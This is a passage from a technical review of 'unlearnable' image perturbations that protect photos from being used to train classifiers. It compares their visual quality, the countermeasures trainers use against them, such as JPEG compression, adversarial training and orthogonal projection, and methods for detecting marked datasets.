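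Reversibility also doesn't improve the image for the public, who see the marked version. How closely that version matches the original depends on how large a change is allowed. Wang and colleagues depart from common practice by working mainly with a limit of 4/255, because they judge from their own example images that 8/255 does not reliably hide the change.

### Changing the lighting instead of the pixels

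Another way to reduce visible damage is to make the change look like part of the photograph. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that turns a picture into a compact code and can rebuild the picture from it. One part of the code, 512 numbers long, describes general content such as the subject and the lighting, and the rest holds the fine detail.

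DiffUE alters only the 512 numbers. It adjusts them using the same procedure as error-minimising noise, so that the rebuilt picture is easier for a ResNet-18 to classify. The changes tend to appear as gentle shifts in light or tone. DiffUE is not a class-wise method, because the changes differ from image to image, but it tests whether a publisher can avoid grain altogether.

On ImageNet images, DiffUE had an SSIM of 0.781, compared with 0.682 for error-minimising noise at 8/255. Two variants of that noise built to survive countermeasures scored lower, at 0.389 and 0.576. Ordinary training ended at 2.11% accuracy with DiffUE and 1.89% with plain error-minimising noise, so DiffUE disrupted training almost as much while scoring higher on image similarity.

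However, the PSNR figures don't fit the stated limits. Meerza and colleagues report that DiffUE's setting for ImageNet corresponds to a maximum change of 4/255, half the budget of the other methods. That limit would guarantee at least 36.1 dB, but they measured 32.9 dB. The other methods' stated limit of 8/255 would guarantee at least 30.1 dB, but they scored between 23.3 and 29.1 dB on ImageNet. Either the changes exceeded the limits or another step, such as compression, also degraded the images. The measurements therefore don't support the claim that DiffUE uses half the budget, and its lead in quality is less certain than the table suggests.

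Natural-looking edits can also reduce fidelity by changing what an image shows. Meerza and colleagues' method has an optional mode that steers the edit towards a chosen attribute, such as curly or black hair in a portrait. The result may be a convincing photograph, but it shows the person with different hair. They measure naturalness with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two collections of images, so it doesn't measure whether each image still shows what it did before.

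Other methods hide the signal in an image's frequencies, the regular ripples of different widths that add up to the image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe one such method from 2025, K-space bispectrum steganography (KBS), as a shortcut designed to resist filtering and avoid visible loss of detail. They give no image-quality scores for it in their survey, and class it as lacking evidence from real deployment.

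### What did viewers think?

Computed scores are a substitute for human judgement, but the designers of these patterns have often judged the images by eye too, as Sadasivan and colleagues did when they chose p_b. Huang, Styborski and colleagues show examples in which a face and the spots on a salamander are clearer with IRP than with CUDA.

Meerza and colleagues asked 56 viewers, recruited through online forums, to judge clean and protected pictures. The group consisted of 26 photographers, 13 digital artists and 17 people who make content for social media. Each participant saw 20 sets of pictures, three of which contained portraits of that participant. Every set had a clean picture and four protected versions. Participants rated naturalness and visible artifacts from 1 to 5, said whether they would find each picture usable, and ranked the protected versions.

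| Version | Naturalness | Visible artifacts | Usable | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.90 | 1.10 | 98.5% | – |
| DiffUE | 4.65 | 1.22 | 98.5% | 1.22 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 3.11 | 3.31 | 61.5% | 2.13 |
| Error-minimising noise | 3.76 | 3.97 | 56.5% | 2.86 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 2.91 | 4.23 | 19.2% | 3.79 |

Participants rejected between about 40% and 80% of the pictures, even though the three kinds of noise had a stated limit of 4/255 here, half the usual limit. This is hard to reconcile with the common description of 8/255 noise as imperceptible. However, the mismatch in the PSNR figures leaves some doubt about whether the noise stayed within its limit. The test was also demanding, because trained viewers compared five versions of the same picture. Someone scrolling past a holiday photograph would probably notice less.

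Usability ratings correlated more closely with visible artifacts than with naturalness. Participants found images with stable error-minimising noise less natural than those with the plain version, but they saw fewer artifacts in them, accepted them more often and ranked them higher. A publisher's customers may therefore accept a slightly odd-looking picture more readily than one with obvious grain.

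The study didn't include speckles, watermarks, tinted blocks, recoloured pixels or class-wise blur, so it can't show which of these patterns does the least visible damage. It also didn't measure how faithful protected pictures were to the originals. DiffUE's pictures could match the clean ones on usability even if DiffUE had changed the original lighting.

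## Which countermeasures let a trainer learn the objects anyway?

A trainer who suspects a hidden pattern can alter the pictures before training or change the training itself. For almost every class-wise pattern, at least one countermeasure restores much of the lost accuracy. The trainer has to pick the right one, because each relies on a particular property of the pattern, such as its small size or fine grain, and does little against patterns without it.

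Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested five countermeasures on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and every training image marked. These are the resulting accuracies on clean test images:

| Pattern | Ordinary training | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup | Adversarial training | Greyscale and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 95.62% | 95.78% | 95.46% | 89.57% | 82.40% |
| Patches around a class centre | 21.47% | 18.47% | 21.68% | 22.76% | 85.67% | 79.33% |
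| One recoloured pixel | 27.24% | 65.12% | 85.27% | 37.56% | 20.10% | 72.14% |
| Autoregressive noise | 10.95% | 12.17% | 12.95% | 14.15% | 72.94% | 82.83% |
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 21.89% | 23.46% | 24.04% | 21.75% | 48.58% | 21.94% |
| Blur with partial restoration (IRP) | 10.39% | 10.85% | 15.21% | 16.03% | 32.21% | 29.42% |

The top row shows the highest accuracy that each countermeasure could be expected to recover. Greyscale and JPEG reduce accuracy to 82.40% even on unmarked images, so the 82.83% for autoregressive noise is a full recovery. The table leaves out class-wise random noise and class-wise error-minimising noise because Huang, Styborski and colleagues considered identical additive noise too easy to remove.

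### Cutting and mixing pictures

Cutout blanks a random square in each training picture. CutMix replaces a random rectangle with the same part of another picture, and Mixup averages two whole pictures. CutMix and Mixup also mix the labels, so if part of a ship picture replaces 30% of a cat picture, the label becomes 70% cat and 30% ship.

Most patterns still work under all three because they cover the whole picture, so any part of it reveals the class. Under CutMix, the network can also get the right label proportions from the areas the two patterns cover.

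CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The rectangle either covers the marked pixel or doesn't, so the network can't use that pixel to predict a label of 70% cat and has to learn from the objects. This probably explains why CutMix restores accuracy to 85.27%. Mixup restores much less, perhaps because it blends the colour of the marked pixel in the same proportions as the labels. Cutout falls in between. A square of 16 by 16 pixels, a common choice for CIFAR-10, hides the marked pixel in up to a quarter of the pictures, and the network can learn only from the object in those.

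### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the training images, within a size limit, to raise the loss. If that limit is at least as large as the pattern, these changes can cancel the pattern, which then stops being a reliable clue to the label.

With a limit of 8/255 per value, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues restored accuracy to 86.36% for class-wise random noise, 85.56% for class-wise error-minimising noise and 85.74% for four colour blocks. The same training on clean images gave 87.16%, so the poisons lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

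The one-pixel pattern covers little area but far exceeds the limit of 8/255, or about 0.03 of the brightness range. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) measured the largest change to any value in each picture, which averaged 0.68 of the range for one-pixel patterns and 0.54 for CUDA. Adversarial training therefore can't undo the recoloured pixel, and accuracy stays at 20.10% in the table and was 11.77% in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test. Adversarial training does somewhat better against CUDA and IRP, with accuracies of 48.58% and 32.21%.

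The outcome also depends on the limit the trainer picks. The publisher computes robust error-minimising noise separately for each image and for one particular limit. Huang, Styborski and colleagues used noise designed for 4/255, trained with that limit, and got 34.45% accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained with 8/255 and got 87.07%. The publisher has to guess the limit before releasing the images, while the trainer can try several, although large limits reduce accuracy on clean data.

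Adversarial training worked less well on the first 100 ImageNet classes. Models trained this way on images with Yu and colleagues' patches reached 28.92% accuracy, compared with 69.76% for clean images. In this test, the patches could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, four times the trainer's limit.

A low score after adversarial training doesn't always mean that the pattern survived. A small vision transformer trained adversarially on CUDA images reached 44.93%, but the same network reached only 47.84% when trained adversarially on clean images. The blur therefore lowered its score by about 3 points, compared with 41 points for the ResNet-18.

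### Greyscale and JPEG compression

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) challenged the belief that no low-compute countermeasure worked well. They examined 12 methods of making perturbations and sorted them by how coarse or fine the perturbations were. Methods that use a barely trained network tend to produce broad areas with strong colour differences, while those that use a fully trained network tend to produce fine grain.

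Liu, Zhao and Larson's explanation is that neural networks tend to fit broad structures before fine ones. To test this, they computed perturbations against the same network at successive stages of its training, and the perturbations became finer-grained with each stage.

Greyscale conversion removes the colour differences. The usual formula replaces the three colour values with 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If a publisher raises red and blue by 8 steps and lowers green by 8, the grey value changes by only 8 × (0.299 − 0.587 + 0.114), or about −1.4 steps. Greyscale doesn't help if the publisher raises all three colours by 8, because the grey value then rises by 8 too.

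JPEG compression removes fine detail. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns of different widths, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finer patterns more coarsely, so most of them disappear at a low quality setting.

For error-minimising noise computed separately for each image, converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy from 21.05% to 93.01%, while JPEG compression raised it to 81.50%. Across all 12 poisoning methods, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 81.73% on average, about 38 points more than the best earlier preprocessing method. A trainer who doesn't know which perturbation to expect can use both greyscale and JPEG compression, as Huang, Styborski and colleagues did.

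CUDA is the clear exception, at 21.94%. Its blur doesn't depend on colour and presumably also alters the broader shapes that compression keeps. IRP was slightly less resistant, at 29.42%, perhaps because it relies on finer detail than CUDA.

### Orthogonal projection

Orthogonal projection is the countermeasure that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed for class-wise patterns. It exploits their linear separability. If a linear classifier can find the pattern, the trainer can use the classifier's weights to remove it:

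1. Fit a linear classifier to the marked images. For CIFAR-10, this gives a matrix W with ten columns, one per class, each containing 3,072 weights.
2. Factorise the matrix as W = QR. The ten columns of Q are at right angles to each other, have length 1, and span the same directions as the columns of W. The matrix R contains the numbers needed to combine them back into W.
3. Arrange the images as the columns of a matrix X and replace X by (I − QQᵀ)X, where I is the identity matrix. QQᵀX is the part of each image that lies in the classifier's directions, and the formula subtracts it.
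4. Train the network on the new images with their original labels.

A picture with only two brightness values, measured relative to the average picture, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the publisher adds (3, 4) to every cat and subtracts it from every ship. A clean cat at (1, 0) becomes (4, 4), and a clean ship at (−1, 0) becomes (−4, −4). With two classes, one column of weights is enough. Suppose the classifier finds the pattern's direction, w = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so Q is (0.6, 0.8), R is 5, and the projection matrix is

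```
I − QQᵀ  =   0.64  −0.48
            −0.48   0.36
```

Multiplying the marked cat (4, 4) by this matrix gives (0.64, −0.48). The clean cat (1, 0) gives the same result, so the matrix has removed the pattern. The marked ship becomes (−0.64, 0.48), so the network can still tell the cat from the ship, but now only by the object.

The projection also removes some of the object. The cat's distance from the average picture falls from 1 to 0.8, because part of its signal lay in the pattern's direction. The projection removes more of the object if the classifier's weights respond to the object as well as the pattern. With w = (4, 4), both pictures would end up at (0, 0), and the network would have nothing to learn.

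On CIFAR-10, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared projection with adversarial training:

| Pattern | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Four colour blocks | 10.32% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| One recoloured pixel | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
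| Patches around a class centre | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| One pixel plus error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Projection beats adversarial training on all four class-wise patterns. For random and error-minimising noise, it recovers about as much accuracy as training on projected clean images gives. It also removes the one-pixel pattern, because projection works regardless of the size of a change. The classifier's weights identify the recoloured pixel, and the projection removes that pixel's influence.

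Autoregressive noise has no fixed direction for a linear classifier to find. The classifier fits images with this noise at 53.97% accuracy, about the same as for clean images, and it learns similar weights from both. The projection therefore removes some information about the objects and leaves the noise in place.

Publishers may be able to resist both countermeasures with the approach in the last row, because the recoloured pixel defeats adversarial training and the added noise makes projection much less effective.

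A simpler countermeasure is to subtract each class's average image, since the average of thousands of cats is a blur with the cat pattern on top. This left accuracy at 13.05% for the patches and 12.62% for the one-pixel pattern. One reason is that the trainer can't subtract the right average from a new picture without knowing its class, so training and test images no longer match. A projection treats all pictures alike and doesn't need their labels. Subtraction can also create a new mark, because the recoloured pixel has the same colour throughout a class and so becomes exactly 0 in every image of that class.

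Projection gets riskier with more classes because it removes one direction per class. On clean images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same image size as CIFAR-10, projection reduced accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. The classifier had only objects to fit, so projection removed the 100 directions that best distinguished them. When the images contained class-wise random noise, projection raised accuracy from 1.30% to 51.23%, probably because the noise had shifted the classifier's weights away from the objects. Adversarial training did better on the noisy images, reaching 58.83%.

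### Sharpening and filtering against blur

CUDA filters each picture, so projection has no fixed array of numbers to remove. Kim and Sandoval-Segura tried to break the link between blur and label in two steps.

The first step sharpens each image with a filter that weights the centre pixel by 2.5 and each of its four direct neighbours by −0.375. The weights add up to 1, so areas of uniform colour stay the same while edges become steeper. Using one fixed filter for all images hardly helps, because each class still has its own combination of blur and sharpening. Kim and Sandoval-Segura therefore draw slightly different weights at random, so that images of one class no longer share a filter.

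The second step applies the discrete cosine transform to the whole picture, rather than to small blocks as JPEG does. The transform describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, and the trainer keeps only the broadest ones. For CIFAR-10, the best setting kept the broadest 30% in each direction, or about a tenth of all the patterns.

| Treatment of CUDA images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
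|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening and filtering | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening and filtering | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |
| Clean images, no treatment | 94.34% | 74.41% | 81.76% |

On CIFAR-10, sharpening and filtering each recover little accuracy alone, but together they restore most of it. Choosing the weights at random adds only 6 points. On ImageNet, nearly all the gain comes from filtering. The filter keeps 121 of the 50,176 frequency components per colour channel, which may explain why accuracy reaches only about half the level reached with clean training data.

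The same treatment restored accuracy to 87.03% for one-pixel patterns and 67.23% for autoregressive noise, but only to 23.17% for four colour blocks. The blocks are about as coarse as a pattern can be, so a filter that preserves coarse features preserves them too. Projection and adversarial training both defeat the blocks easily. Kim and Sandoval-Segura did not test IRP.

### Trying many transformations

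A trainer can also search for a countermeasure by trial and error. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) start with the marked images and add altered copies, one type of alteration at a time. The alterations include blurring, swapping colour channels, and shrinking or growing the bright areas. After each addition, they train a network and keep the new copies only if accuracy on clean images rises.

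The method improved on orthogonal projection for 11 of the 13 ways of making perturbations tested. For autoregressive noise, it more than doubled accuracy, but projection had reached only 13%. It did not beat projection on one-pixel patterns.

The method may work less well in practice than the experiments suggest, for two reasons. The networks were pretrained on unmarked ImageNet pictures, which could account for some of the recovery. The experiments also used the same clean test set to choose the alterations and to measure the final accuracy. A trainer would need labelled clean pictures to run the search, and accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on pictures not used in it.

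D-VAE uses a neural network to rebuild each picture without the perturbation. In tests reported by Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *FUSE*, training on the rebuilt pictures gave 91.20% accuracy for Yu and colleagues' patches, 91.77% for autoregressive noise and 88.95% for one-pixel patterns. No other countermeasure discussed here does as well on all three.

### What the trainer pays

A countermeasure has drawbacks if the pictures are clean, or if only some of them carry a pattern. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The figures come from three studies with slightly different baselines, and the computing requirements are rough estimates based on how each method works.

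| Countermeasure | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 94.68% | 95.50% | almost none |
| Greyscale | 94.68% | 92.41% | almost none |
| JPEG at quality 10 | 94.68% | 85.38% | almost none |
| Greyscale and JPEG | 94.68% | 83.79% | almost none |
| Orthogonal projection | 94.37% | 90.16% | one linear classifier |
| Adversarial training, three search steps | 94.37% | 87.16% | about four times the training |
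| D-VAE | 94.66% | 93.29% | one more neural network |

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because each search step takes about as much as an ordinary training step. Training with three search steps therefore takes about four times as much computation, and training with the ten that Huang, Styborski and colleagues used takes about eleven times as much. Hapuarachchi and colleagues' method expands the training set to five or six times its original size, and its search requires training a new network for each alteration tested.

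It is less certain how much sharpening and filtering reduce accuracy on clean images. On clean CIFAR-100 images, keeping 40% of the ripples along each side lowered accuracy from 72.80% to 61.05%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, keeping 30% gave an accuracy of only 46.55%, far below the roughly 78% for sharpened CUDA images at the same setting. Accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 images also rises and falls erratically as the filter gets weaker, so these figures are a poor guide to the loss.

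### How publishers responded in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods design their perturbations to resist particular countermeasures. The two most relevant methods from 2026 make a separate perturbation for each image, so they show what publishers can achieve if they give up the simpler class-wise pattern.

Cai and colleagues designed FUSE after finding that many earlier perturbations become less effective when a trainer filters fine ripples out of the images. One such filter reduced accuracy by only about 4 points when the training images were clean, but raised it from 13.54% to 54.16% when they contained Yu and colleagues' patches. The filter helped much less against error-minimising noise, raising accuracy only from 16.42% to 23.56%.

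FUSE trains a small network to generate perturbations of at most 8/255 per value. Each training step deletes a random frequency band from the perturbed image, and the generator has to make what remains easy to classify. A second loss term rewards perturbations that spread their energy over many frequencies, and a third rewards agreement between a classifier's predictions from the low and high frequencies. The random deletion matters most. Without it, accuracy after filtering was 57.35%, compared with 10.13% for the full method.

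Accuracy with FUSE also stayed between 10% and 15% under Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, adversarial training, orthogonal projection and D-VAE. The result for adversarial training, 10.80%, is surprising, because other perturbations of up to 8/255 usually fail against it. Cai and colleagues probably took their figures for the older methods under projection from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' paper, because the two sets match to two decimal places. If so, they did not test FUSE and the older methods against projection in the same set-up.

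FUSE is weaker against heavy compression. Cai and colleagues describe accuracy as close to guessing over a wide range of JPEG settings, but they report 54.56% at quality 10 and 35.16% at quality 20. Accuracy comes near 10% only at the mildest settings.

Some countermeasures are unintentional. A company that builds a face recogniser cuts each face out of its photograph and resizes it to a standard format. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) showed that this routine step destroys most protection. Cropping removes whatever the publisher added outside the face, and resizing smooths out fine grain.

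LPID simulates this step when computing error-minimising noise. In each round, it crops and resizes the marked photograph, checks how easily a network classifies the result, and adjusts the noise in the original. This moves the noise into broader ripples, raising the share of its energy in ripples that survive resizing from 33% to 93%.

Oh and colleagues pasted faces onto background scenes and trained recognisers to tell 25 people apart, so guessing would be right 4% of the time. After cropping and resizing to 112 by 112 pixels, accuracy on clean faces was:

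| Protection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| Error-minimising noise over the whole photograph | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise on the face only | 37.0% |
| LPID | 6.8% |
| LPID, with JPEG at quality 85 before cropping | 20.8% |

The last row matters because social media sites often compress uploaded pictures. Even mild compression triples the recogniser's accuracy, but leaves it far below 72.8%.

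Oh and colleagues also tested Segue, a 2025 method that trains a generator to make perturbations for known people. With resized faces and the correct identities, it held the recogniser's accuracy to 21.2%. For people outside the generator's training set, it gave almost no protection, and accuracy reached about 72%. A class-wise pattern made from random numbers avoids this problem because the publisher can draw a new one for each new person.

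*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes Provably Unlearnable Examples, a method that derives a guaranteed upper limit on the accuracy a model can reach. The guarantee holds only under the conditions of its proof. In Cai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, filtering out the fine ripples raised the accuracy of models trained on this method's images from 2.62% to 56.23%, compared with 63.20% for filtered clean images.

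### Released images can't be updated

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all of these methods. The publisher can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so a trainer can store the pictures until someone develops a countermeasure that works. A pattern therefore has to withstand future countermeasures as well as those available at release.

The history of the class-wise patterns supports this objection. The one-pixel pattern of 2022 withstood adversarial training, but by 2023 orthogonal projection could restore accuracy to almost 88%. CUDA, introduced in 2023, held up well against the countermeasures its inventors tried, but a year later sharpening and filtering raised accuracy on CUDA-poisoned CIFAR-10 to 78.53%. Anyone who had relied on either pattern could mark new pictures differently but could not protect the old ones.

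A pattern can still be a nuisance, because someone who gathers millions of pictures from the web may not want to compress all of them heavily, or train for four times as long, when only a few might carry a pattern. It is less of a nuisance if the trainer can pick out the marked pictures and treat or discard only those.

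## How can a trainer detect a class-wise pattern?

A trainer can check whether a dataset contains patterns or which of its images carry them. The whole dataset is easier to judge than a single image, because thousands of images together can reveal even a faint pattern. But a trainer who wants to treat or discard only the marked images has to judge each image individually.

### High accuracy on the release, low accuracy elsewhere

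The simplest sign is that the model does very well on the released images but badly on clean images collected independently. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with class-wise random noise. The model classified 100% of held-out images correctly when they carried the noise, and 10.46% when they didn't.

A validation split from the same release hides the problem because its images carry the pattern too. Even so, a perfect validation score should raise suspicion on a task where a good network normally gets about 95%.

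A trainer can check with as few as 50 new, clean photographs. A model with 95% accuracy would get 47 or 48 right, and a model with 16% accuracy about eight. Accuracy often falls somewhat on photographs from a new source, as with the cows on the beach, so a small drop is weak evidence of a class-wise pattern. A different camera is much less likely to explain a drop from 100% to near guessing.

Zhu, Yu and Gao also describe a sign that a trainer can check without clean images. With a learning rate of 0.0001, their network didn't learn clean CIFAR-10 properly but reached 100% training accuracy on marked images. A network that learns this easily at such a low rate is probably not learning to recognize the objects.

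### Averaging the images of a class

A trainer can also look for the pattern directly. Suppose that the brightness at one position varies across a class with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, is only an eighth of that spread, so nothing about a single picture shows that the value has moved. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and their average has a standard error of

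0.25 / √5000 ≈ 0.0035

A fixed pattern is the same in every image, so averaging doesn't shrink it. It stands almost nine standard errors from the clean average.

The trainer doesn't have the clean class average but can expect it to be smooth, since thousands of cats in different poses blur together. If neighbouring values in a picture have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them in the class average has a standard error of about 0.0011. Random class-wise noise makes half of all neighbouring pairs differ by 16/255, or 0.063, which is more than 50 standard errors, so the average would look grainy once the trainer increased its contrast. Four tinted blocks are smooth inside, but they would leave straight edges through the middle of the average picture.

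Detection is less certain with smaller classes. With 1,200 images per class, as in ImageNet, an 8/255 pattern amounts to 4.3 standard errors at each position. With 50 photographs of one person, it amounts to less than one, so the trainer would have to combine evidence from many positions.

Averaging still works when the pattern varies somewhat within a class. Handwritten zeros average to a blurred zero, and Yu and colleagues' patches average to the centre of their class. Averaging fails on autoregressive noise because each draw is as likely as its negative, so the average tends to zero. It also fails on a class-wise blur because, apart from the rescaling of each picture, the average of the blurred pictures is a blurred version of the clean average, which was already smooth.

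A trainer can detect other patterns by measuring how much each pixel varies within a class. One-Pixel Shortcut sets one pixel to the same colour in every image of a class, so that pixel's variance is zero. The speckles that Evtimov and colleagues set to full brightness also have zero variance. Lossy compression would raise the variance slightly, but it would probably still be low enough to stand out. The trainer can then find the marked images by checking which ones have that colour at that position.

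### Can a very simple model fit the data?

Zhu, Yu and Gao's Simple Networks Detection fits a linear classifier or a two-layer network to the dataset and checks its training accuracy, without estimating the clean average. Such models fit clean photographs poorly, so the method flags the dataset if accuracy exceeds 70%. A three-layer network fits clean images too well for this test.

They also prove that a linear classifier can separate images with class-wise random noise if the images are large enough. For N images in C classes, with d values per image and a noise of ±ε at each value, the probability that the marked images are linearly separable is at least

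1 − NC (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

The proof uses the patterns as the classifier's weights. An image's own pattern adds dε² to the score of the correct class. The signs in the patterns are random, so other contributions mostly cancel. Another class's pattern is unlikely to add more than dε²/4, and the original image is unlikely to shift any score by more than dε²/3. When these bounds hold, the correct class scores above 2dε²/3 and every other class scores below 7dε²/12.

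For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the formula gives a probability of at least minus 845,000, which is no guarantee. Images would need more than 250,000 values, or about 290 by 290 pixels, before the bound rose above zero. The corresponding theorem for colour blocks replaces d with the number of blocks, so it gives no guarantee for four or 16 blocks either. The experiments are much more persuasive. A classifier that used the patterns as weights, without any training, correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 marked images.

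The table gives results for CIFAR-10, including a brightness test from the same paper. The method flags a dataset if the accuracy is above 70%.

| Training images | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Brightness lowered by 0.5 | Brightness raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Class-wise random noise | 100% | 99.13% | 100% | 99.84% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 100% | 99.66% | 100% | 100% |
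| Four colour blocks | 97.15% | 99.82% | 98.74% | 99.84% |
| One recoloured pixel | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% | 85.13% |
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |
| Autoregressive noise | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |

The linear classifier flags every pattern here except autoregressive noise, which is known not to be linearly separable. The two-layer network also flags autoregressive noise. This is surprising because Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that the noise did not harm a network with two fully connected layers. A network that could detect the noise should have relied on it and done worse on clean images. The two networks may have differed in width or training.

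The CUDA result also casts doubt on Sadasivan and colleagues' view that their blur is not linearly separable. However, they looked at the changes to the images, whereas this classifier was fitted to the blurred images themselves.

The brightness test, which Zhu, Yu and Gao call the Bias-shifting Noise Test, uses a full ResNet-18. The trainer adds 0.5 to every value in the training images, or subtracts 0.5, and then tests the network on unshifted images held back from the release. The shift ruins much of what the network would normally learn about objects, but it preserves the differences between pixels and therefore most patterns. The test doesn't flag CUDA, presumably because the blur shows only in the object's own edges. But CUDA's score of 13.62% is far below the 49.08% for clean images, so an unusually low score might be a warning too.

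Both methods can work when the publisher has marked only part of the data. With brightness lowered by 0.5, the score for class-wise random noise was 77.53% when 60% of the images carried it, 65.92% at 40% and 53.07% at 20%. The test's threshold is 70%, so it detects the noise at 60% but misses it at 40% and 20%.

### How reliable is the 70% threshold?

Of 30 marked datasets, the linear classifier missed six at this threshold and the two-layer network missed one. The six included autoregressive noise, but the linear classifier detected all the random, block, error-minimising, one-pixel and blur patterns.

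Neither method raised a false alarm, but Zhu, Yu and Gao tried only three clean datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet). With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. An easy clean dataset would trigger a false alarm, since a linear classifier gets around 90% of MNIST's handwritten digits right. The threshold should therefore depend on how well a simple model does on comparable clean data.

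When each image has more values than there are images, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels. The first 100 ImageNet classes have about 120,000 training images, with 150,528 values each at the usual size, so high training accuracy would be little evidence of a pattern. A trainer could instead test the classifier on a validation split held out from the release, since those images carry the pattern too.

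Augmentation can also hide the pattern from a simple model. With strong cropping, colour changes and greyscale conversion, the two-layer network reached 27.41% training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and 27.28% on images with sample-wise error-minimising noise. The trainer should therefore run the test on the images as released.

### Finding the marked images

To find the marked images in a mixed dataset, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, use the fact that networks learn patterns faster than objects. Their method has four steps:

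1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, and train a network briefly on one of them.
2. Test it on the other half. It should already get the marked images right, so treat the images it gets wrong as clean.
3. Give these images new labels, such as "clean cat" in place of "cat", and keep them in the training data. The network then learns to put other clean cats in the new class too, which counts as a mistake and exposes them.
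4. Repeat until a round finds few new clean images, with a check after several rounds to retrieve marked images that landed among the clean ones.

The paper's error rates need care. For error-minimising noise on 20% of CIFAR-10, it gives a false acceptance rate of 5.7%, a false rejection rate of 17.1% and an accuracy of 83.3%. By the paper's own formulas, those rates would mean an accuracy of about 92%. The numbers fit together only if the rates are the shares of errors among flagged and unflagged images. Read that way, they give the following results, with the share of marked images found before the slash and the share of clean images wrongly flagged after it:

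| Pattern | 20% marked | 40% marked | 60% marked | 80% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 18% / under 1% | 72% / under 1% | 97% / 6% | over 99% / 9% |
| One recoloured pixel | 58% / 1% | 83% / under 1% | 95% / 3% | 95% / under 1% |
| Patches around a class centre | 6% / 2% | 52% / 1% | 94% / 6% | 98% / 13% |
| Autoregressive noise | 3% / 2% | under 1% / under 1% | 2% / under 1% | 98% / 82% |

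The method works well when most images carry a pattern. When only 20% do, it misses most of them, unless the pattern is a single pixel. An accuracy of 83.3% at that level is only slightly better than the 80% that comes from labeling every image clean. For autoregressive noise, the method flags either almost nothing or almost everything.

Detection works better on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes with 20% of the images marked, the same calculation gives detection rates of 94% for error-minimising noise, 79% for the recoloured pixel and 62% for the patches, with 5% to 7% of clean images flagged. On CIFAR-10 with 80% marked, Yu, Zheng and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 90.61% when they purified only the flagged images and 85.91% when they purified every image.

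Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) report much higher detection rates in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*. They added class-wise error-minimising noise to half of the pictures in a 43-class German traffic sign dataset, then trained a small convolutional network to label each picture as poisoned or clean. The network correctly labelled 99.97% of test pictures at a noise limit of 16/255, 99.66% at 8/255 and 99.11% at 4/255.

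But this detector was trained on thousands of pictures labelled as marked or clean. If the test pictures carried the same 43 patterns, as the setup suggests, the results show that a network can recognise patterns from its training. A trainer with a new release has no such labelled examples.

### Dark edges in blurred pictures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, built a detector for class-wise blur after noticing that CUDA pictures tend to be dark along their edges. This is probably because a filter at the edge reaches beyond the picture, where the software fills in zeros. With CUDA's usual 3 by 3 filter, a pixel at the edge loses about 20% of its brightness on average, or about 59% if the filter's main weight falls outside the picture.

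The Edge Pixel-based Detector adds up the red, green and blue values separately along each of a picture's four edges. A linear classifier, trained in advance, uses the resulting 12 numbers to detect whether someone has blurred the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the detector on mixtures of six kinds of marked images, three blurred and three not. It correctly classified 87.6% to 90.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.9% of pictures from 20 ImageNet classes.

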